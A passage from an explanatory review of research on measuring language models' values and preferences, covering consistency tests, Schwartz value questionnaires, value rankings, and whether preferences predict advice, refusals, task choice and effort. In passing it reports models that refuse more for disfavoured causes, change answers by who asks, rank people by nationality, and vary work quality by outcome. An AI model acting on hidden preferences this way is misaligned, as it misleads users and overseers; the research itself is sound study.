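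A video script is written for someone else to read aloud, so the model may be predicting what that person would say. The researchers did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Either change would be a problem for anyone using one fitted scale to predict the model's choices in every context.

A model's choices may also depend on who asks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites a test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model that Anthropic published in April 2026. In that test, the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered a single family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

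### Do stated amounts of money add up?

If a model states its judgments in dollars, the researcher doesn't have to infer the size of a preference from how often the model chooses an option. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers show whether a model's judgments of value fit a single scale, but not what the model itself values, because they are guesses about someone else.

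In one type of question, the model had to give the most that the person would pay for an item. In another, it was shown two offers with their prices and had to give the change in the second price that would make them equally attractive. Suppose the model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. X would then leave the person $100 better off and Y $150 better off, so raising Y's price by $50 would make the offers equally attractive. If the model answers $90 to the second type of question, no pair of values for the two flights can match all three answers.

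Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then gave each item the value that best fitted all the averages, and tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would produce. They did this for nine combinations of a person and a type of purchase. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed the test in all nine. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four, but its errors for hotels were the largest of any model, so its answers were probably noisier rather than more consistent.

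The typical error was 2% to 5% of the price for flights and 2% to 6% for apartments, so a single scale would be close enough for many purposes. For hotels, the typical error was 19% to 45%, but the sets of questions differed too much to compare types of purchase fairly.

The order of the offers was much more stable than the amounts. Ford and colleagues compared the direct and indirect estimates for 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, the two estimates differed significantly in 42% to 88% of pairs, but they clearly favoured different offers in only one to six pairs.

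### People also change their answers

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of respondents chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the researchers instead described the same programmes by how many people would die, only 22% chose the certain option.

The prices people put on things also depend on the question. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. The number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary for comparison. Models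 may have a similar difficulty when they value a hotel room on its own.

Many psychologists think that people have firm views about some things and construct answers to other questions when asked, so they don't usually conclude from such results that people have no values. Ford and colleagues note that when people's choices form cycles, the options tend to be nearly equal in value, and that serious violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. The models look similar, since they keep very different outcomes in the same order and reorder close ones.

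Models may be steadier than people when the question stays the same, as GPT-5.4 was in the study of fictional lives. It is unclear whether they are also steadier when the question changes, because the experiments on ladders, settings and prices did not put the same questions to people. Ford and colleagues propose giving people their test to find out whether models depart from a single scale more than the people whose judgments they stand in for.

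## Value questionnaires and observed conversations

Psychologists usually measure people's values with questionnaires, and the answers form much the same pattern in many countries. Researchers can compare a model's answers with this pattern. Other researchers instead look for values in a model's replies to ordinary requests.

### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of ten basic values, which are broad goals that guide people's choices in many situations. A later version divides them into 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals on opposite sides. Self-direction is next to stimulation, because someone who wants independence can easily seek novelty too, and both conflict with conformity. One axis sets openness to change against conservation, which includes security, conformity and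 tradition. The other sets self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, against self-transcendence, which includes benevolence (caring for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

The current questionnaire describes 57 fictional people, three for each of the 19 values. One description is "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The analyst averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57, because some people give high ratings to everything. The analyst then correlates each pair of values across respondents, which gives a 19-by-19 table, and uses multidimensional scaling to turn it into a map.

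*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses human data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The samples weren't representative, but the participants' values form a circle in the order the theory predicts, as they have in hundreds of other samples. The order supports the theory, but the roughly round shape is weak evidence, because scaling would also spread the points over a disc if every pair of values were equally dissimilar.

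The circle doesn't show which values people hold most strongly. If everyone rated power one point higher, every correlation would stay the same. The ranking comes from the average scores, and people in most cultures put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A model could therefore match the human circle while having very different priorities.

### Giving the questionnaire to models

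Correlations between values can only be calculated across respondents who differ, so Rozen and colleagues had to create a population from each model. They gave the questionnaire to six models, 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The others also told the model to answer as one of the following:

- someone with a particular title and surname
- someone with a particular age, gender, occupation and hobby
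- a character the model had made up
- someone with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", which the researchers call a value anchor.

They fitted each resulting map to the human one with Procrustes alignment and added up the squared distances between matching values. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7, where lower numbers mean a closer match:

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Made-up character | Value anchor |
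|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The scores appear to equal one minus the squared correlation between the two maps, so 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. On that scale, two unrelated maps of 19 points would typically score about 0.92. GPT-4's map under the basic prompt was therefore barely closer to the human map than an unrelated map would be, while every model's map was close to the human one with value anchors.

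Rozen and colleagues also worked out why the anchors succeed. A model gives its highest score to the anchored value, slightly lower scores to the values next to it on the circle, and the lowest scores to those on the opposite side. In five of the six models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave. Suppose that with an anchor at angle φ, the value at angle θ gets a score of cos(θ − φ). If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between two values is

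r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

With 19 values, this gives 0.95 for neighbours and −0.99 for the values furthest apart, so scaling has to produce a circle. The researchers spaced the anchors evenly, but the prompt mentioned only one value, and the model had to infer how such a person would feel about the other 18. This is good evidence that models have learned which values go together in people, but it doesn't show which values a model favours when nobody assigns it one.

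The results for names are in some ways more striking, because a title and surname don't directly indicate a person's values. Gemma 2 9B still scored 0.12, so the differences it associated with the names followed the human pattern.

The basic prompt comes closest to asking about the model's own values. Under this prompt, GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for people close to oneself 18th, where people rank it first. Models also gave inconsistent answers to descriptions of the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that such answers probably reflect artefacts of the training data rather than a coherent value system. The inconsistency supports this conclusion, but the lack of a circle in the answers doesn't, because running the same prompt 300 times is like having one person fill in the questionnaire 300 times. That person's small variations wouldn't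 necessarily form a circle either.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had this problem with newer models in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They asked 35 people and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rank the same 140 statements about values by priority. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no model's map scored above 0.38 for similarity to the human map. But the human map was based on differences between people, and each model's map on differences between ten runs of the same prompt. Two of the Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no differences to map.

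The average orders allow a fairer comparison. The researchers found three main viewpoints among the people, and the median correlation between a model's average order and its best-matching viewpoint was only 0.14. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since people sorted the statements into columns on a screen while models had to write out all 140 labels in order. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1 at a temperature of zero, the new average order had a correlation of just 0.10 with the old one.

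In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole countries. They asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, and did the same with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average scores. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less than the people of any country. The researchers take this as a sign of narrow values, but it would be expected if each model is more like one respondent than a nation. The difference in averages is better evidence that models answer differently from people, though it may partly reflect how models use survey scales.

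### A circle without any answers

The circle can appear even when nobody answers the questionnaire. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) fed the 57 descriptions to embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then treated each position in the list as a respondent and the number there as that respondent's rating of the description.

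At first, nearly all the descriptions looked alike because they share so much wording, and few negative correlations separated opposite values. The researchers fixed this by averaging the 57 lists and subtracting the average from each one. Psychologists use the same calculation to correct for people who give high ratings to everything.

Across the 171 pairs of the 19 values, the similarities from the best embedding model had a correlation of 0.74 with those from people's answers, explaining 55% of the variance. Scaling produced a recognisable circle, with power roughly opposite universalism. Some values were out of place. Stimulation, for instance, was closer to hedonism than in the human map. The questionnaire is available online, so it may have been in the embedding model's training data, but the researchers doubt that this matters much, since they gave the model no information about what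 they were trying to reconstruct.

These similarities describe what the sentences mean. The embedding model gave no ratings, so the data don't show how much it favours fun, duty or power. A system trained to write in praise of cruelty would still need to represent kindness and generosity as similar to use the words correctly. Meaning may also explain part of the human circle, because people who agree with one sentence about obeying rules tend to agree with another that means nearly the same thing. The 45% of the variance that the embeddings don't explain could come from real differences between meaning and motivation, noise in people's answers, or biases in the training text.

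*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds similar evidence inside chat models. It identifies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to Schwartz's ten values, both when the model expresses a value unprompted and when a prompt tells it to. The directions cluster to match the broad regions of Schwartz's circle. This shows that the model organises the values much as people do, but a model needs that structure to portray any set of priorities, including ones it doesn't normally express.

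### Dimensions from models' own words

Schwartz's list was designed for people, so it may leave out values that matter more for an AI system. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (*Beyond Human Norms*, 2024) tried to build a list from scratch with a method called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models to name the words that best described their values, and varied settings such as temperature to create 525 respondents. The replies contained 43,884 words, of which 197 were distinct.

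The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain why certain answers occur together. They grouped words that appeared in the same replies, refined the groups by meaning, and had GPT-4 name them. This gave three dimensions:

- **Competence:** words such as "accuracy", "knowledge" and "helpful"
- **Character:** words such as "empathy", "kindness" and "altruism"
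- **Integrity:** words such as "fairness", "confidentiality" and "accountability".

These sound like the values of a good employee. Base models gave a much more varied list of 564 distinct words from 183 respondents, and the words formed four groups similar to the ends of Schwartz's two axes. For example, the base model LLaMA listed family, money, health and religion, while the instruction-tuned Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence and objectivity. The three dimensions probably describe the assistant character and not the training text, since the base models didn't produce them.

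Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that two words can appear in the same list without the values they name being correlated. They matched the words from ValueLex to Schwartz's ten values and found that the resulting correlations mostly contradicted Schwartz's circular arrangement of those values. They also doubt that changing a model's temperature creates respondents with different values.

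Their own method starts by using language models to extract the values expressed in text that other models have written. Removing duplicates and rarer values left 123. They then asked 33 models for advice on 123 questions, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. Each model answered under 21 prompts, which made 693 respondents. An automated evaluator scored the values in the replies, and principal component analysis reduced the scores to five factors.

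| Factor | Values that contribute strongly |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure; stability and safety count against it |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic |

Risk-taking correlated at −0.78 with Schwartz's security and 0.60 with self-direction, so it largely reproduces the axis between openness and conservation. Rationality is more distinctive, because its correlation with each of the ten human values was below 0.5.

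Ye and colleagues report that their five factors fit the data better than Schwartz's values do. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups scored 0.56, and his ten values scored 0.23. But psychologists usually want at least 0.90, and the five factors did slightly worse than Schwartz's values on another standard measure.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem, because 20 of the 21 prompts were value anchors based on Schwartz's theory. These prompts told 660 of the 693 respondents to emphasise a particular value. The sine-wave pattern shows that a model told to emphasise one value also scores higher on neighbouring values and lower on opposing ones. This suggests that emphasising one value does affect how the others correlate, contrary to what Ye and colleagues argue. The five factors may therefore describe how models portray people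 with assigned values at least as much as how the models themselves differ.

### Ranking 3,302 values from chat replies

A model can also reveal its priorities when it answers a request that never mentions its values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, created the data for the largest ranking of this kind. They drew random pairs from more than 3,000 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users. AI models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict, along with versions worded to favour one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business.

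Twelve models answered the requests. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then placed each reply on the scale. The researchers selected 43,960 varied requests on which the models' scores differed widely.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* treats each request as a contest between its two values and fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each model, with an extra term to correct for wording that favours one side. The 3,302 values each appear in only about 27 contests on average, so many of the individual scores must be rough.

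To test the rankings, Tim fitted them to 90% of the contests and predicted the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. It was 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.6% for o3. High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has settled priorities, because the list produces some easy pairs, as the one in *Utility Engineering* did. For example, it includes "ethical negligence" and "manipulation", which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom.

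Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean weak priorities either. In one request, a user helping the police with a cold case asked how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and recommended working with forensic experts. Its reply scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". Legal justice won, even though both scores are in the half of the scale for opposing a value. A flat refusal may express very little of either value, so a small difference in grading can decide the winner. This could partly explain the result for o3, which refused outright much more often than the other models.

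The models' rankings differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked "copyright respect" and "political sensitivity" near the top, while Grok-4 ranked both much lower, and the two models' rankings were negatively correlated. GPT-4.1-mini favoured values related to customer service. Grok-4 scored "dramatic craft" 7.10 above "narrative restraint", which implies that drama would win 99.9% of evenly worded contests. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 1.73, which implies that drama would win 85%. The requests were chosen because models disagreed on them, so the rankings probably exaggerate how much the models differ in everyday use.

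The labels can also be misleading. The Claude models ranked "self-preservation" fairly high, but in some requests the label might refer to the user's safety rather than the model's. Tim recommends reading the requests behind a label before interpreting its score.

Tim also tested whether the rankings held in longer conversations, using Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns. The test covered 20 pairs of values and the four models with the most predictable rankings. In the conversations, the models favoured the predicted value more often than chance, though the result was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores were closer together. Most of the pairs had large predicted differences, so the test provides little evidence about pairs with small ones.

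### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

People and models can answer the same questionnaire, so a model's scores can be compared with a large body of human data. The questionnaire also covers all the values in the theory, including ones that rarely come up in everyday requests for help. But the answers are the model's descriptions of itself. An assistant trained to sound considerate may rate benevolence highly however it behaves elsewhere, and its training text may have included the questionnaire.

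Chat replies are closer than questionnaires to how people use models, and they don't require the model to describe itself. But a reply depends on what the user wants. If a user asks for a thrilling story and the model writes one, the score for "dramatic craft" may reflect obedience more than a taste for drama. The results also depend on the judge. Claude 4 Opus graded all the replies, and five of the 12 models were Claude models. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, so it may leave out values more typical of other models.

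No group of people has answered the 43,960 requests, so the rankings can show that Grok-4 and Claude differ but not which is closer to people. *Value Faces* (2026) suggests one way to fill this gap by rating the values people show in their conversations, adjusted for each person's usual level. Across conversations, the average correlation was 0.26 between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and −0.17 between opposite values. The circle can therefore appear faintly in how people vary from one conversation to the next. Rating a model's ordinary conversations in the same way would give researchers enough variation to look for a circle without telling the model to play 300 different people.

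## Whether the recovered values predict what models do

A fitted utility scale can predict further answers without measuring anything the model values, as the alphabetical program showed. Predicting what a model does on a different task is a stronger test, because a habit tied to one kind of question is unlikely to carry over. It also matters more in practice, since few users ask a model to choose between two disasters.

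Recovered values can be tested on three kinds of prediction. The easiest is predicting a held-out choice of the same form, such as another A-or-B question about saving lives. Predicting a choice in another form is harder. Examples are what advice the model gives a user, which move it makes in a game, or which painting it would save from a fire, as in the open-ended questions of *Utility Engineering*. The hardest is predicting the model's actions and effort, which means what it refuses to do, which task it takes on, and how well it works.

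### Advice about donations

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed leading models. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and converted the choices into Elo ratings. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the Elo rankings.

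In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. Ratings derived from the models' advice correlated with their preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. So all five models tended to recommend the recipients that ranked higher in their own preference ratings, without being told to.

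The result is less surprising because the two questions are close in meaning. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" may both lead a model to judge which cause is better. To reduce refusals, the researchers also acknowledged in the advice question that the decision was subjective, but they note that this may have invited the models to use their own preferences. Still, a user who asks for such advice probably doesn't know that the model has a ranking of the causes.

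### Choice tests and games

Games test whether preferences measured one at a time still hold when they conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and both players received ten tokens per round. The model's partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

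- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

Every move also had a stated effect on the environment. The researchers assumed that the model values an outcome as

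U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

up to a fixed unit, where X is the model's money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental result. The weights m, |q| and e add up to one. The altruism parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

Suppose the model contributes a token and gets 0.4 tokens back, while its partner gets 0.8. The model loses 0.6 tokens overall. If only money matters, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a is greater than 0.6(1 − a), or when a is above about 0.43.

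But a model might also keep its tokens because it didn't plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the values together with five features of the decision process: how reliably the model picks the better move, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it moves at random.

The researchers also gave the models ten established choice tests and five new ones, which involved dividing money with another person or giving up money for an environmental cause. They fitted the same utility formula to the answers.

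Without instructions about what to value, the models looked much less generous in the games than in the tests. All three had an altruism of about 0.5 in the tests, meaning they valued the partner's money about as much as their own, but close to zero in every game. The environment also got much less weight in the games. Only inequality had a similar weight in both, and it was almost zero.

In all three games, the models still earned more for themselves in the final round than their test answers predicted. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because in that round there was nothing left to plan for.

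The games can detect altruism when it is present, so the near-zero altruism of uninstructed models reflects how they played. The researchers gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. When the instructions set altruism to 0 or 1, the average estimates were 0.05 and 0.93 from the games, and 0.01 and 0.96 from the tests. The environmental estimates from the common-pool game are less reliable. Models told to value only the environment got an average environmental weight of 0.42 in that game, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 in the other games. Taking less from the stock can help both the environment and the player's own earnings, so the moves may not show which one the model cares about.

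Choices in one game predicted choices in another fairly well. For the instructed models, Abels and colleagues used the values and decision features recovered from one game to predict moves in a second, without refitting. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly.

The models may have played selfishly because a game with tokens suggests that the aim is to win, whereas a question about sharing suggests fairness. The researchers used only one description of each game, so they couldn't test this explanation. If it is right, neither altruism estimate is the model's real one, and developers would need to measure altruism in settings like those where people will use the model. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique separation of values from decision errors.

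Measuring the model's beliefs directly can also reduce this ambiguity. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then estimate the loss function that best explains the decisions. Suppose a model puts the chance of cancer at 30% and recommends surgery. If it is minimising expected loss, it must treat a missed cancer as at least 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

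### Refusing, choosing tasks and ending conversations

Refusals are closer to action than advice is. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get each model to choose between two recipients, up to a limit of 100. All five models refused more often when asked to choose between less-preferred recipients, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The stated reasons for refusing also varied with the recipient. For three of the models, 51–61% of refusals involving their least preferred recipients included the statement that the choice was a personal decision, compared with 96–99% of those involving their favourites. A reader couldn't have detected this pattern from a single refusal. The preference may not have caused the refusals, though. Controversy about some recipients might lead a model both to rank them low and to avoid discussing them.

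A model can also show a preference by choosing what to work on. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 research report, had Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks and then begin the one it chose. A Thurstone model fitted to choices among 10,000 tasks gave each task a utility. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and avoided harmful requests. A linear probe trained on Gemma's internal activity as it read each task alone predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86.

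The probe's scores also changed when Gemma's preferences did. When a prompt told Gemma that it loved or hated a topic such as cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks on that topic correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose them. To test whether activity along the probe's direction affects choices, the researcher strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other in 300 pairs on which Gemma was undecided. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random changes had no effect on average. So the direction that predicts Gemma's utilities has some influence on its choices, at least when they are close.

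These preferences depend heavily on the character Gemma is playing. Under the prompts about topics such as cheese, the new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. The original probe failed completely for a sadistic character, whose favourite tasks were harmful requests.

Self-reports also predict task choice. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate their motivation to do about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose which of two tasks to do. In every model, a rating 50 points above the other task's on the 100-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a task by at least 2.2. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average, but when it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

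The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) fits utilities to whole conversations, with a zero point that separates good ones from bad ones. Creative work scores 1.32, and attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into breaking its rules) score −1.63. The paper reports that models try to end low-scoring conversations when they have a stop button. This links the fitted scale to an action, but training could have produced both the scores and the behavior. Developers teach models to resist jailbreaks, so a model might end those conversations even if it had no general tendency to leave low-scoring ones. Tedious tasks, which score −0.33, would be a better test because assistants are supposed to finish them.

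### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People often put more effort into things they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether seven models do the same. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers first fitted each model's utilities in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and American policies.

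The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of the rankings were as troubling as those in *Utility Engineering*. For instance, the models tended to place people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

The researchers then asked the model for four kinds of writing: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which weren't told about the outcomes, compared the two entries in both orders and could declare a tie.

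Of the 8,400 such pairs, 3,865 had a winner. Of those, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The table compares this result with the study's other tests, all with ties left out.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
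| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome or help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The models could write entries the judges liked better, since telling them to try harder worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also didn't simply ignore the sponsor's promise. Their entries were worse when the sponsor promised a harmful outcome, such as funding biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, even after the researchers removed refusals.

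A larger utility gap didn't reliably make the preferred side more likely to win either. The preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, but Ackerman reports in *do llms have desires* that this came entirely from the policy questions, where models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for those they liked. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

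The pooled result is precise enough to rule out a large effect. If the true win rate had been 54%, the study would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it. Even at the top of the interval, 53.6%, the preferred outcome would produce only about three more wins than losses in every 100 pairs, including ties. The results for individual models are much less precise, because each combination of model and task had only about 138 pairs with a winner. To pass the study's strict test, the preferred outcome would have had to win roughly 64% of those pairs. No combination reached that threshold, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect in one model.

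The study also tests preferences about how many people are saved better than preferences about who is saved, because the outcomes it compares could differ in both. In the examples the paper lists for religion, every top outcome saves 1,000 people and every bottom outcome saves one, so the comparison mostly tests whether models work harder to save more lives. Since they apparently don't, it would be surprising if they worked harder for one nationality than another, but the study doesn't test that separately.

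### Why preferences might not affect effort

A model may have preferences and still work equally hard whatever is at stake. Developers train assistants to answer every request well, and a conscientious translator likewise does a proper job for a client she dislikes. The results for harmful outcomes suggest that models don't always work equally hard, but the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

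The success of the effort instruction doesn't rule out this explanation. Ackerman treats it as evidence that the models weren't already doing their best. But the instruction may act as a request for a different kind of text. It lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66, and it made rare words more common. The judges tended to favour these changes. So the models could produce work that the judges preferred, but this doesn't show that they were holding back effort they could have made for a better cause.

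The outcomes may also have been too similar in kind. Saving one person is still a good reason to write well, so a model could care enough about either outcome to do its best. But this can't explain why even the most attractive outcomes led to no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

The models may have recognised that the sponsor was fictional. Ackerman doubts this because the harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. In their written reasoning, the models also took the promise at face value much more often than they questioned it. This reply is reasonable, but a model might avoid helping with a biological weapon even in an obvious fiction.

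The researchers also tried tasks with objective scores. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5% for less preferred ones and 57.3% with no incentive. These figures provide little evidence about motivation, because telling models to try harder didn't improve their scores on such tests either.

Slama and colleagues did find a small effect on accuracy. They told their models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the 72 recipients. With 9,427 questions for each recipient, they could detect differences of less than one percentage point. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no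 clear pattern.

The study found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but this part of it could have detected only large differences. It compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite on 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, with five runs per task and recipient. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on the general tasks, or 10 on the cybersecurity tasks.

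Nahum and colleagues found a stronger link between motivation and quality. The correlation between a model's rating of its motivation and a judge's score for its work was 0.33 when the model gave the rating before the task and 0.41 when it did so afterwards. But the tasks differed, and some, such as counting to a billion, are tedious and impossible to finish in one reply. Ackerman points out that a model's rating of a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. His study avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

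Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed the motivation given in the prompt. Telling models that a task was meaningless, or that there was no point in trying hard, reduced their effort and the quality of their work. Offering rewards or encouragement had mixed effects. The discouraging prompts come close to telling models not to try, so following instructions could explain the drop.

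If training has made models work hard on everything, an experimenter could look for preferences by giving a model a fixed number of words or tool calls to divide between two projects that benefit different causes. The model couldn't do its best for both, so the experimenter could compare how it divided its effort with its fitted utilities.
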